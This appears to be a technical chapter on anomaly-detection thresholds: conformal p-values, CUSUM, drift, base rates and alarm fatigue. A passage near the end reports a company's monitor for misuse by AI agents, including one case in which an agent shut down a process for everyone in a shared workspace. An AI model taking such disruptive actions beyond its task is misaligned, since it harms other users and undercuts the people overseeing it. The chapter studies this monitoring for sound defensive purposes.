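Engineers usually set the threshold using calibration readings, which are normal readings they did not use to fit the model. They score these readings and place the threshold at a quantile, the value below which a chosen share of the scores fall. If the pump plant has 10,000 calibration readings and only the ten highest scores exceed the threshold, the false alarm rate should be about 0.1%. With 144,000 readings a day, the plant would get about 144 false alarms a day.

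The quantile is only an estimate. Another 10,000 readings from the same pumps would give a slightly different threshold.

### Conformal p-values

A small correction turns the quantile into a guarantee that holds for any number of calibration readings and any scoring method. For a new event and n calibration scores, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) ÷ (n + 1)

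The system flags the event if p is at most α, the false alarm rate that the engineers will accept. If nine of 999 calibration readings score at least as high as the new reading, p is (9 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1), or 0.01.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that if the new reading is normal, every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally probable. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, and p is its rank from the top divided by 1,000. For p to be 0.01 or less, the score must be among the top ten, which has a probability of exactly 10 in 1,000. Ties can only make p larger. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model, so a poor model will miss faults but will not raise extra false alarms. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) stresses that the calibration readings must not be used in training.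 Otherwise, the new reading would be the only one not used to train the model, and the scores would no longer be exchangeable.

With n calibration readings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), or 0.001 when n is 999. If the engineers set α below 0.001, the system will never flag anything. To allow one false alarm a day across the plant, they would need α = 1/144,000 and at least 143,999 calibration readings.

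The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, and they have only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses an earlier result that describes how the false alarm rate varies between calibration sets. For continuous scores, the rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 999 readings and α = 0.001, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and about 14% of calibration sets give a false alarm rate more than twice the target. The relative spread shrinks roughly as 1/√(nα), so engineers need more data to reliably achieve a lower false alarm rate.

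Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values to be valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. This makes detection less sensitive. With 1,000 calibration readings, one version raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* reports that, across 20 random trials, such corrections reduced false discoveries in the unluckiest ones but also caught fewer anomalies.

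### Testing many events at once

The plant tests 100 pumps every minute. With α at 1%, the system would flag one healthy pump a minute on average. Engineers can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, works on a batch of m p-values:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m.
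3. Flag the k events with the lowest p-values.

With 100 pumps and α = 10%, the system flags a lone suspicious pump only if its p-value is 0.001 or less. If five pumps look suspicious, it flags all five if each has a p-value of 0.005 or less.

The p-values in a batch are not independent, because the system compares every pump with the same calibration readings. If those readings happened to score low, all 100 pumps will look slightly stranger than they are. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg limit still holds despite this dependence, again on average over calibration sets.

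However, the limit applies to an average over batches, and a batch without flags counts as having no false ones. When every pump is healthy, any flag is false, and the procedure can raise one or more flags in up to 10% of such minutes, or up to 144 minutes in a day without faults. Where faults are rare, nearly all of a day's flags can be false while the procedure stays within its limit.

The shared calibration set causes a bigger problem when engineers pool the p-values to test whether a whole batch is normal. Fisher's combination test adds up −2 log p over the batch and raises an alarm if the total is too high. The small error that all the p-values share grows with the batch instead of averaging out. Bates and colleagues show that for large samples, when the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate actually has a rate of 20.5%. At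 the plant, 999 calibration readings and half an hour of new ones would be enough to produce this rate. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%. Engineers can fix the test by using a corrected critical value.

### Thresholds beyond the recorded scores

With 10,000 calibration readings, a conformal threshold cannot bring the plant below about 14 false alarms a day. To go lower, engineers have to extrapolate beyond the highest recorded score, using a formula from extreme value theory. For a wide range of score distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high initial threshold t approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale β and a shape ξ. A positive ξ means that very high scores are fairly common, zero means that they become exponentially rarer, and a negative ξ means that scores have an upper limit.

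If N of the n calibration scores exceed t, the threshold for a false alarm rate of q is

z = t + (β/ξ) × [(qn/N)^(−ξ) − 1]

or t + β log(N/qn) when ξ is zero. Statisticians call this the peaks-over-threshold method. In 2017 Siffer and colleagues adapted it to streams of data in two algorithms. As *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) explains, SPOT is for streams whose distribution stays the same and DSPOT for streams that drift. SPOT keeps refitting the tail as ordinary high scores arrive, while DSPOT first subtracts a recent average from each reading.

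The method assumes nothing about the bulk of the scores, but it does assume that the curve fitted to recorded scores above t still holds beyond the highest one. The curve is correct only in the limit as t approaches the top of the distribution. Setting t too low lets ordinary scores distort the fit, but setting it too high leaves too few scores to fit.

The squared Mahalanobis distance D² from the pump example shows how much depends on the fit. For healthy pumps, its tail is exactly exponential, with ξ = 0 and β = 2. Suppose the engineers set t at 7.8, which 200 of their 10,000 scores exceed, and want one false alarm a day. An estimate of ξ from 200 scores typically errs by about 0.07, so an error of 0.1 would not be surprising. If β is still 2, the results are:

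| Estimated ξ | Threshold on D² | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 18.8 | 12 a day |
| 0 | 23.8 | 1 a day |
| 0.1 | 32.2 | 1 in about 67 days |

None of the three thresholds would flag the hot but unusually still pump, whose D² was 15.7. Healthy pumps across the plant produce about 56 readings a day at least that extreme, so no threshold on single readings can flag that pump and also keep false alarms to one a day.

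### Adding up small departures

One slightly warm reading is weak evidence of a fault, but twenty in a row are strong evidence. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, collects this evidence over time. Engineers first convert each reading x to standard deviations from the normal mean, y = (x − μ)/σ, and then update two sums that start at zero:

C⁺ᵢ = max(0, C⁺ᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

C⁻ᵢ = max(0, C⁻ᵢ₋₁ − yᵢ − k)

The first sum grows when readings run high and the second when they run low. The allowance k makes both sums fall back towards zero while the process is normal, and the system raises a flag when either sum exceeds a limit h. According to the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026), k should be half the shift engineers most want to catch, because this choice gives the shortest average delay for a given average time between false alarms.

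Suppose healthy pumps average 60 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, and one pump reads 62, 63, 62, 64 and 65 degrees in successive minutes. A rule that flags single readings more than three standard deviations above the average flags none of these. With k = 0.5, the upper sum adds the number of standard deviations each reading is above the average, minus 0.5. It rises to 0.5, 1.5, 2.0, 3.5 and 5.5, and passes a limit of 5 at the fifth reading.

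The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the two rules by the average number of readings before a flag, with k = 0.5 and h = 5 for the CUSUM:

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Single readings beyond 3 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM raises false alarms less often than the single-reading rule and detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast. The single-reading rule detects large shifts slightly faster, so engineers often run both. They can also restart the sums at h/2 instead of zero after a repair, in case the repair failed. This cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430.

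If each of 100 pumps gives a false alarm every 465 readings, the plant gets one about every five minutes. The CUSUM's advantage grows as the engineers allow fewer false alarms. By a standard approximation, raising h to about 10.7 gives one false alarm a day across the plant and an average delay of about 22 minutes in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. A single-reading rule with the same false alarm rate needs a limit of about 4.5 standard deviations and takes almost three days to detect the same shift.

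These figures assume independent Gaussian readings with a known mean and standard deviation. A pump's temperature changes slowly, so one warm minute usually follows another. A CUSUM on raw temperatures would therefore raise more false alarms than the table implies. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by predicting each reading from the previous ones and running the CUSUM on the prediction errors.

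Even a well-tuned CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough, and so will any test with a fixed error rate that engineers repeat on each new stretch of data. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) makes this objection to ADWIN, a popular drift detector that limits the false alarm probability within each window but not over the whole stream. The paper proposes PITMonitor, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. This suits a monitor whose alarm triggers an expensive step, such as replacing a model. Operators of a plant where pumps will need repairs for decades would usually care more about the number of false alarms per month.

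### A fixed budget of flags

Engineers sometimes start with the number of flags that storage or operator time allows, and lower the threshold until they reach that number. One example is CMS, a detector on the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The collider produces 40 million collisions a second, and a first filter, called the level-1 trigger, permanently discards most of them. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that the trigger has 3.8 microseconds to decide on each event and keeps 100,000 a second.

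Most of the trigger's rules look for patterns that physicists expect. Since 2024, two novelty detectors have run alongside them. AXOL1TL scores the particles and jets that the trigger has already reconstructed, and CICADA scores the raw pattern of energy in the detector. CMS trained both on randomly selected collisions. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) reports an allocation of about 150 events a second for CICADA's medium threshold, counting only events that no other rule selects. That is roughly one collision in 267,000.

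The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that the two detectors selected more than four billion events in 2024. Other level-1 rules also selected most of these, but almost 740 million would have been lost without the detectors. Vami's *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that the events only the detectors selected account for less than 1% of the level-1 trigger's total rate.

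The events AXOL1TL selects show that its scores track something physical. Those with two muons form clear peaks at the masses of two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, and the selection favours the rarer, heavier Z boson more strongly. CMS has not yet searched this data set for new particles, so nobody knows whether the extra events contain any.

Physicists can also use the budget to compare novelty detectors fairly, by holding the rate fixed and seeing which one catches more. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that for most simulated new signals, the fifth version of AXOL1TL, introduced in 2025, catches more events than the fourth at the same total rate. GELATO, the first novelty trigger for ATLAS, another detector on the same collider, has been set more cautiously. Its first stage keeps one event a second and its second stage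 keeps one every ten seconds, while the eventual targets are 500 and 10 a second.

A budget fixes only the number of flags, so if no new particle exists, the triggers will still fill their quota with the most unusual ordinary collisions. With a single threshold, one kind of unusual event can also take up the whole budget. The CMS Collaboration acknowledges that its detectors are biased toward busy, high-energy events, which other rules typically collect already. *DECADE* (2025) addresses this bias with quantile regression, which learns a separate threshold for each value of a chosen quantity such as momentum, so that low-momentum collisions are compared only with each other. The plant's engineers could treat the hot pump at midnight in the same way.

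CMS has tested a similar scheme on recorded data. In a search for heavy particles that decay into two jets, physicists kept the 1% of events with the highest scores and looked for an excess at any particular mass. One of their five methods let the threshold vary with mass, because very heavy events would otherwise look anomalous just for being rare. When the team added simulated signals to simulated data, every method was more sensitive than a search without novelty scores but less sensitive than one designed for that signal. In the real data, Vami reports, no method found an excess above three standard deviations, the minimum physicists usually require to call a result evidence.

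### When normal changes

Conformal and quantile thresholds fail when new normal readings no longer resemble the calibration readings. Suppose engineers set a limit of 66.2 degrees in spring, which a healthy pump exceeds in 0.1% of readings. In summer every pump runs two degrees (one standard deviation) warmer. The false alarm rate rises to 1.8%, and the plant goes from 144 false alarms a day to about 2,600. If winter makes every pump two degrees cooler than in spring, false alarms fall to about three a day, but a fault has to heat a pump two degrees more to reach the limit. A CUSUM reacts to drift even more strongly, because it is designed to catch small, lasting shifts. With h = 5, it would flag a typical pump within about ten minutes of the change.

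For inspection robots, *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) lists the environment, operator behaviour and worn hardware as sources of drift. At CMS, the scores shift with the detector's condition and the number of collisions that overlap in one event, so the team has to monitor the triggers and retrain them periodically.

One response is to give recent or similar calibration readings more weight. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, use a bound from earlier work that shows how much of the guarantee survives:

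false alarm rate ≤ α + Σ wᵢdᵢ ÷ (W + 1)

Here wᵢ is the weight of calibration reading i, between 0 and 1, and W is the sum of the weights. The distance dᵢ measures how much the probabilities change when the new reading and reading i swap places, which shows how far the data are from exchangeable. With equal weights, α = 1% and a distance of 0.05 for every reading, the bound is about 6%. The actual rate may be much lower, but nobody can compute the distances without knowing the distributions.

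Lower weights on old readings shrink the second term but leave less data. The smallest possible p-value becomes 1 ÷ (W + 1). If each reading counts 1% less than the one after it, W cannot exceed about 100, and the system cannot work at a false alarm rate below about 1%. Martinez Gil and colleagues therefore learn the weights from past prediction errors, keeping their total at or above a set minimum. They choose weights that spread recent p-values evenly between 0 and 1, as they would be if the data were exchangeable and normal. Their method can give high weight to errors from the same point in an earlier cycle, which would help a plant that runs on a daily cycle, but it assumes that the past data are mostly free of faults.

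Reweighting does not always help. *VX-One* (2026) tested it on a malware classifier over four months of changing software. Reweighting changed coverage (the share of cases in which the conformal prediction included the right answer) by at most 2.2 percentage points, in no consistent direction. The mix of malware families had changed, but the features of harmless and malicious files had stayed much the same, so there was little to correct. The paper describes reweighting with estimated weights as a mitigation, not a guarantee.

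Engineers can test for drift by training a classifier to tell old readings from new ones. If its error rate, averaged over the two groups, is 40%, the distributions are at least 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 apart, on a scale where 0 means identical. An error rate of 50% does not show that the distributions are identical, since a better classifier might find a difference. *VX-One* concludes that failing to detect drift does not show that the readings are exchangeable.

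### Slow faults that look like drift

A system that updates its threshold or its model of normality to follow harmless drift may also follow a fault. Atarmla works out the cost for a simple self-adjusting threshold in *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026). After each reading, the system changes its threshold q by

q_new = q_old + η(e − α)

where e is 1 if the system raised a flag and 0 if it did not, and η sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose a pump's threshold is in degrees, with α = 1% and η = 0.1. Each flag raises the threshold by 0.099 degrees and each quiet minute lowers it by 0.001, so the two balance when one reading in 100 produces a flag, about 14 a day.

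Adding up these changes over any period gives an exact identity:

flags − α × readings = (final threshold − initial threshold) ÷ η

As long as the threshold stays within bounds, the long-run flag rate settles at α, whether the pump is healthy or failing. If a fault makes the pump run two degrees hotter permanently, it produces 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 extra flags, after which the system treats the new temperature as normal. A bearing that warms by 0.1 degrees a day adds only one flag a day to the usual 14, so after 100 days the pump is ten degrees hotter but the flag rate is still close to its target.

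The fault can still be detected from the number of flags. Each flag makes the next one less likely, so the number varies much less than it would if flags were independent. For this pump, Atarmla's formula gives a standard deviation of about 2.7 flags over ten days, compared with 12 for independent flags. In simulations with twelve combinations of settings, the formula matched the measured variation to within 3%. The ten extra flags from the warming bearing would stand out only to an engineer who used the correct figure of 2.7. The threshold has also risen by a degree over the ten days, which is simpler to check.

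Neither sign shows whether a fault or the weather caused the rise, and Atarmla proves that this limit applies to any detector using the same readings. Suppose healthy pumps may warm or cool by up to v degrees a day, and the engineers require a false alarm rate of at most α for all such drifts. If a fault adds 2v degrees a day to a pump that would otherwise cool by v, its readings are identical to those of a healthy pump warming by v. The system therefore flags both pumps at the same rate, which is at most α.

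A fault slower than v can go undetected even when nothing else is changing. A fault between v and 2v can go undetected only if harmless drift runs in the opposite direction, so the paper's conclusion that every fault slower than 2v is invisible is too broad. Some faults escape detection because engineers set no limit on total drift, so adding a fixed ceiling that no healthy pump ever reaches will eventually catch the warming bearing.

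Shortcuts that avoid recalibration can have the same weakness. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) sets a conformal threshold on differences between scores, which emphasises sudden increases and makes its detector less sensitive to slow shifts of either kind. With a reading every ten seconds, the paper's expected false-alarm rate is about one every three hours.

Engineers need information beyond a pump's own readings to tell a slow fault from drift. They can inspect the pump before adding its recent readings to the normal data, or measure the outside temperature and subtract its effect. They can also compare pumps. Hot weather warms all 100, while a failing bearing warms only one, so a threshold on the difference between a pump and the plant average can stay fixed through the summer.

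## Why most flags can be false

A threshold limits the share of healthy readings that a system flags, but an operator who receives a flag needs to know the precision, which is the share of flags that turn out to matter. When healthy readings vastly outnumber faulty ones, most flags can be false even if the system flags only one healthy reading in 1,000.

### Precision and the base rate

Precision depends on the detection rate d, the false alarm rate a and the base rate b, which is the share of all events that matter. Out of N events, Nb matter, and the system flags Nbd of them. The remaining N(1 − b) events are normal, and the system flags N(1 − b)a of those. Dividing the true flags by all the flags gives

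precision = bd ÷ [bd + (1 − b)a]

This is an instance of Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a flag given a fault into the probability of a fault given a flag.

Suppose ten of the pump plant's 144,000 daily readings are faulty, and the system detects 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 0.001. It raises 9 true flags a day. The 143,990 healthy readings produce about 144 false ones, so precision is 9 ÷ 153, or about 6%.

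| Case | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 144 | 5.9% |
| System detects every faulty reading | 10 | 144 | 6.5% |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.0001 | 9 | 14 | 38% |
| 100 faulty readings a day | 90 | 144 | 38% |

Finding more of the faults would barely change precision, because the system already finds nine of the ten faulty readings. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current value would raise precision as much as having ten times as many faults.

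The formula is easier to interpret as odds:

true flags ÷ false flags = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [d ÷ a]

Here d ÷ a is 900, so a flag multiplies the odds of a fault by 900. That is strong evidence, but the odds start at about 1 to 14,400 and rise only to 1 to 16. For half the flags to be true at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 16,000.

Faults are so rare that a detector that never raised a flag would be right about 99.99% of readings. This helps explain why the system seems far more reliable when it doesn't flag a reading than when it does. Only one of the 143,847 unflagged readings is faulty.

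AUROC does not reflect the base rate, because it compares one novel event with one normal event at a time. If the scores of healthy and faulty pumps follow bell curves of the same width, a detector that catches 90% of faults at a false alarm rate of 0.001 has an AUROC of 0.999, but its precision at the plant is still only 6% because faults there are rare.

AUROC also covers false alarm rates that no plant could tolerate. Consider two detectors, each with an AUROC of about 0.95:

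- Detector A gives 90% of faulty readings a higher score than all but one in 1,000 healthy readings. It scores the other 10% no differently from healthy ones.
- Detector B gives every faulty reading a higher score than 95% of healthy readings and a lower score than the other 5%.

Detector A catches 90% of faults while raising 144 false flags a day. Detector B catches no faults unless it raises about 7,200 false flags a day.

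Precision measured on a test set can be misleading too, because researchers usually include far more abnormal events than a working system would encounter. In the jet engine test, 21 of the 32 flagged engines were abnormal, a precision of 66%, but more than a third of the engines tested were abnormal. If only one engine in 100 were abnormal, the same detector's precision would be about 3%.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

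Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to computer security. The fallacy in the title is people's habit of ignoring how rare something is when they interpret a test for it. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms. His argument rests on these assumptions:

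1. A small installation, with a few dozen computers and users, writes about 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day.
2. It suffers about two attempted intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 50,000.
3. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms and can respond to only a few, especially if half of them are false.

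If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be true. If it caught 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would be true. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be true, even if it caught every intrusion. At that rate, if ten records count as one event, the officer would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones.

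The third assumption, about how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, had the least evidence. Axelsson found no experiments on this, so he relied on studies of power stations, mills and ships. These suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false.

In 1999 Axelsson doubted that even detectors with hand-written rules could catch most intrusions while meeting the required false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. A longer version of his paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared this requirement with published test results. The statistical anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best rule-based detector in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military research agency, came close to the requirement. Axelsson suspected that the evaluation made rule-based detectors look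 better than they were, because the harmless background traffic apparently changed little between training and testing.

Two other detectors came close. Both had learned patterns of normal program activity from sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Axelsson did not class them as anomaly detectors, but they resemble novelty detection closely enough to weaken his contrast between anomaly detectors and rules.

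The figures also depend on treating every group of ten records as a separate test. Axelsson conceded that an impostor using a stolen account might leave traces in many more records, giving a detector more evidence. He called his base rates subjective and wrote that it would take as much work to prove that detectors could never meet the standard as to prove that they could.

### The gap between unusual and harmful

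Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why security teams rarely used detectors that learn normal network traffic, although researchers had published many. They argued that finding attacks is unlike the tasks where machine learning had succeeded. An online shop loses little when it recommends the wrong book, but a false alarm on a network takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack may do serious damage. Learning programs are also better at finding things similar to their examples than things unlike them. Ordinary traffic varies so much that harmless activity often looks new, and researchers had little realistic public data on which to test their detectors.

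Another obstacle is what Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. A detector can establish that an event is unfamiliar, but the analyst needs to know whether it is an attack. That depends partly on local policy, since a bank may forbid file-sharing traffic that a university considers routine.

The semantic gap would lower precision even if a detector made no statistical errors. Suppose the plant has one new kind of fault a month and 50 new but harmless events, such as cleaning cycles and sensor replacements. A detector that flagged all 51 and nothing else would identify novelty perfectly, but only 2% of its flags would be faults. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to look for a narrow class of attack and to examine why their detector raised each flag.

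Use of learned detectors seems to have grown since then, but the evidence is patchy. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 security practitioners. Eighteen used intrusion detection systems, but only two reported using tools based on machine learning. Baselines for user sign-ins were common in Abnormal AI's 2026 survey, though a baseline doesn't have to be learned. In a newer approach, a language model reads a record of events and judges whether they are harmful, rather than whether they are novel. This addresses the semantic gap directly, provided the model knows what the organisation permits.

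### Flags in practice

In 2019, Kokulu and colleagues found that staff in security operations centres, which monitor networks for attacks, did not regard false positives as a significant problem. Alahmadi and colleagues wanted to explain this puzzling result. They surveyed 20 practitioners, of whom 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. They also interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres. The "99%" in their paper's title is one analyst's estimate.

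Interviewees attributed most of these alarms to what one called benign triggers, where a rule correctly matches an event that has a legitimate cause. One customer sold furniture that included a "drop table", and each sale set off an alarm because the same words are a database command to delete a table. More accurate matching would not help, since the words were there. The researchers recruited a small sample of interviewees through senior managers, so the estimates show how analysts see the problem more than how large it is.

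Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), measured the problem at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre's rule-based network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts between 2018 and 2022. The researchers worked with the centre's analysts to sort the 14.4 million alerts from the final 20 months by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
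|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Precision was 0.01% if the team wants to know only about successful attacks, and at least 27% if it also wants to know about failed ones. Axelsson's guess of two attempted intrusions a day now looks far too low for attempts and too high for successes. The centre had about 6,800 alerts a day from failed attempts, but only 11 successful attacks in four years. Four of those 11 could not have been detected from the network alerts, so even that many alerts did not ensure good detection. The centre runs an unusually open research network, so a company's figures could be quite different.

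Hospital alarms can be checked more directly, because experts can often tell from stored heart traces whether an alarm was right. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm for 461 intensive care patients over 31 days. The monitors sounded 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Four nurse scientists examined all 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm problems and judged 88.8% of them false. When pairs of these scientists rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

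One patient with weak electrical signals on several leads accounted for 45% of the 12,671 alarms. About 80% of the other alarms were false, even assuming that all of that patient's were. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and deadly rhythm, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat. True alarms did not always need a response. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, the study found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm. Only 12 were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. Broader estimates, such as the figure of up to 85–99% in *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, include clinically insignificant alarms as well as false ones.

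For AI agents, the available figures come mostly from companies with products to sell. Snowflake, a cloud data company, reported in 2026 on 610 of its own agent sessions that its detector had flagged as possible misuse:

- 21 were confirmed detections.
- 2 were candidates.
- 26 needed more context.
- 561 were authorised engineering or security work.

Confirmed cases make up 3.4% of the total, which would rise to 8% if every unresolved case proved harmful. Snowflake does not present this as production accuracy, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers used a conservative standard. The review gives no results for unflagged sessions, so the detection rate is unknown. Most false flags came from legitimate work that looked risky, such as permission checks and defensive security reviews. These resemble the benign triggers in security centres, even though a language model had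 judged the content.

Information about permissions can remove many such flags. In another trial, Snowflake ran a two-stage detector on about 6,000 sessions by staff whose job was to attack its systems. The detector first found risky activity by every participant, but raised no alerts once it accounted for what they were authorised to do. Among about 12,000 records of ordinary engineers' agents, it flagged three users. Further analysis confirmed one case, in which an agent had shut down a process for everyone in a shared workspace. Three flagged users are too few to estimate precision reliably, and this trial counted users, whereas the other review counted sessions.

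The hospital monitors use fixed limits and rhythm algorithms, the supercomputing centre uses rules, and Snowflake's detector evaluates content, so none of these systems detects novelty. Their results show that low precision is common when serious events are rare, but not how a novelty detector would perform in the same settings.

### When false flags cost less

The number of false flags is a poor measure of the work they cause, because the time needed to check each one varies. The pump plant's 144 false flags would take up all 24 hours of the operator's day at ten minutes each, but only 48 minutes at 20 seconds each. An analyst can quickly dismiss, for example, a warning about outdated software that the organisation has already decided to keep.

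But even quick decisions add up. The supercomputing centre automatically blocked the source of 45% of its alerts, which still left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. At 20 seconds per alert, reviewing them would take each team member more than eight hours a day.

Some flags also take longer than expected to recognise as false. Drew and colleagues found that in eight of 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, only one of the seven heart traces was free of interference, and the bedside screen often did not show it. A nurse relying on the screen would then probably have taken the alarm as real. People can also learn to ignore true alarms when false ones are frequent.

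#### Grouping related flags

Engineers can group readings by pump so that the operator judges a pump instead of a single reading. If all ten faulty readings come from one pump, the base rate rises from 1 in 14,400 readings to 1 in 100 pumps per day. But the false alarm rate per pump also rises. If false flags occur independently, 76% of healthy pumps will have at least one in a day. Referring every pump with a flag would give the operator about 76 healthy pumps and one faulty one, a precision of just over 1%.

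Precision improves only if the system also uses the number of flags in a group. If it referred a pump after seven flags in a day, it would nearly always catch the faulty pump and would refer a healthy one about once every two weeks, for a precision of about 93%. This assumes false flags are independent. If they come in runs of ten, perhaps because each start-up looks abnormal for ten minutes, about 13 healthy pumps a day would reach seven flags and precision would fall back to about 7%.

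Both kinds of clustering occur in practice. All 1,114 alerts from successful attacks at the supercomputing centre came from three attacks, 1,101 of them from one, so an analyst would need to investigate only three incidents. In the hospital, one patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat set off more than 30,000 alarms. A nurse could have greatly reduced that number by changing the patient's settings.

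Grouping can discard information that an investigator needs later. The centre's monitor combined many scanning alerts from one attacker into a single summary without listing the machines the attacker had scanned. As a result, Yang and colleagues could identify a target in only 52% of the 14.4 million alerts. They recovered many more targets from connection logs, but the centre keeps those logs for only two years.

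#### Waiting for a repeated signal

A system can also wait for a signal to persist, as a CUSUM does when it adds up small departures. If the pump plant required two flags in consecutive minutes from the same pump, independent false flags would produce such a pair about once a week. If a false flag had a 30% chance of repeating a minute later, they would produce about 43 pairs a day. Precision would improve in both cases, but alerts would come at least a minute later.

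Drew and colleagues' data show that a short wait before sounding alarms might prevent many of them. One cardiac unit used alarms for changes in the ST segment, a part of the heart trace that can reveal poor blood supply to the heart. Of 6,196 such alarms, 80% ended within 30 seconds and only 9% lasted more than a minute. The standard criterion requires a change lasting at least a minute, so waiting that long would have removed most of the alarms without losing any that met it. But a minute's wait would be far too long for a patient whose heart had stopped.

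For computer intrusions, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long to wait after a signal before acting on it. In simulations, a simplified version of this policy did better than acting after a fixed number of signals. The right delay depends on how fast the harm develops. In one attack at the supercomputing centre, the intruder got into a database server at 3:42 a.m. and downloaded files to it two minutes later.

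#### Harmless events worth knowing about

An operator may want to know about some novel events that pose no threat. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a surge of unfamiliar network messages. After considerable effort, the analyst's team traced it to a new security tool that other staff had installed without telling them. Another analyst described asking customers whether they had changed a server that had gone quiet, which the customers then had to check. Counting such flags as false understates their value, because they reveal gaps in the team's knowledge of its own network.

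Most of that value comes from the first flag from each cause. At the supercomputing centre, the most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system and never documented. The team needed to learn about it only once, and later alerts served only as reminders to update the record.

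## Choosing which flags go to a human operator

When a system flags an event, it can carry on, take a safe action by itself, or refer the event to the operator. Carrying on does no harm unless the event matters. A safe action, such as stopping a pump, prevents damage but wastes money if the pump is healthy. A referral takes up the operator's time and delays the decision, and it helps only if the operator decides correctly.

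### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the event matters, L the loss that timely action would avert, and q the chance that the operator recognises an event that matters. Let c be the cost of review and delay, and s the cost of stopping a healthy pump. The expected losses are:

- Carry on: pL
- Stop the pump automatically: (1 − p)s
- Refer: c + p(1 − q)L

Referring is cheaper than carrying on if c + p(1 − q)L is less than pL, which simplifies to

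p × L × q > c

Suppose a fault that nobody catches costs the plant $20,000, the operator recognises 80% of faults, a review costs $40, and stopping a healthy pump costs $1,500. The best response then depends on the probability of a fault:

| Probability of a fault | Carry on | Stop automatically | Refer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20 | $1,499 | $44 | Carry on |
| 6% | $1,200 | $1,410 | $280 | Refer |
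| 50% | $10,000 | $750 | $2,040 | Stop |

Referral is cheapest when the precision of the flags is between about 0.25% and 27%. The plant's flags have a precision of about 6%, so they are worth reviewing even though most are false. The calculation leaves out the cost of healthy pumps that the operator stops by mistake. If the operator stopped 5% of the healthy pumps reviewed, a referral at 6% precision would cost about $70 more, but it would still be the cheapest option.

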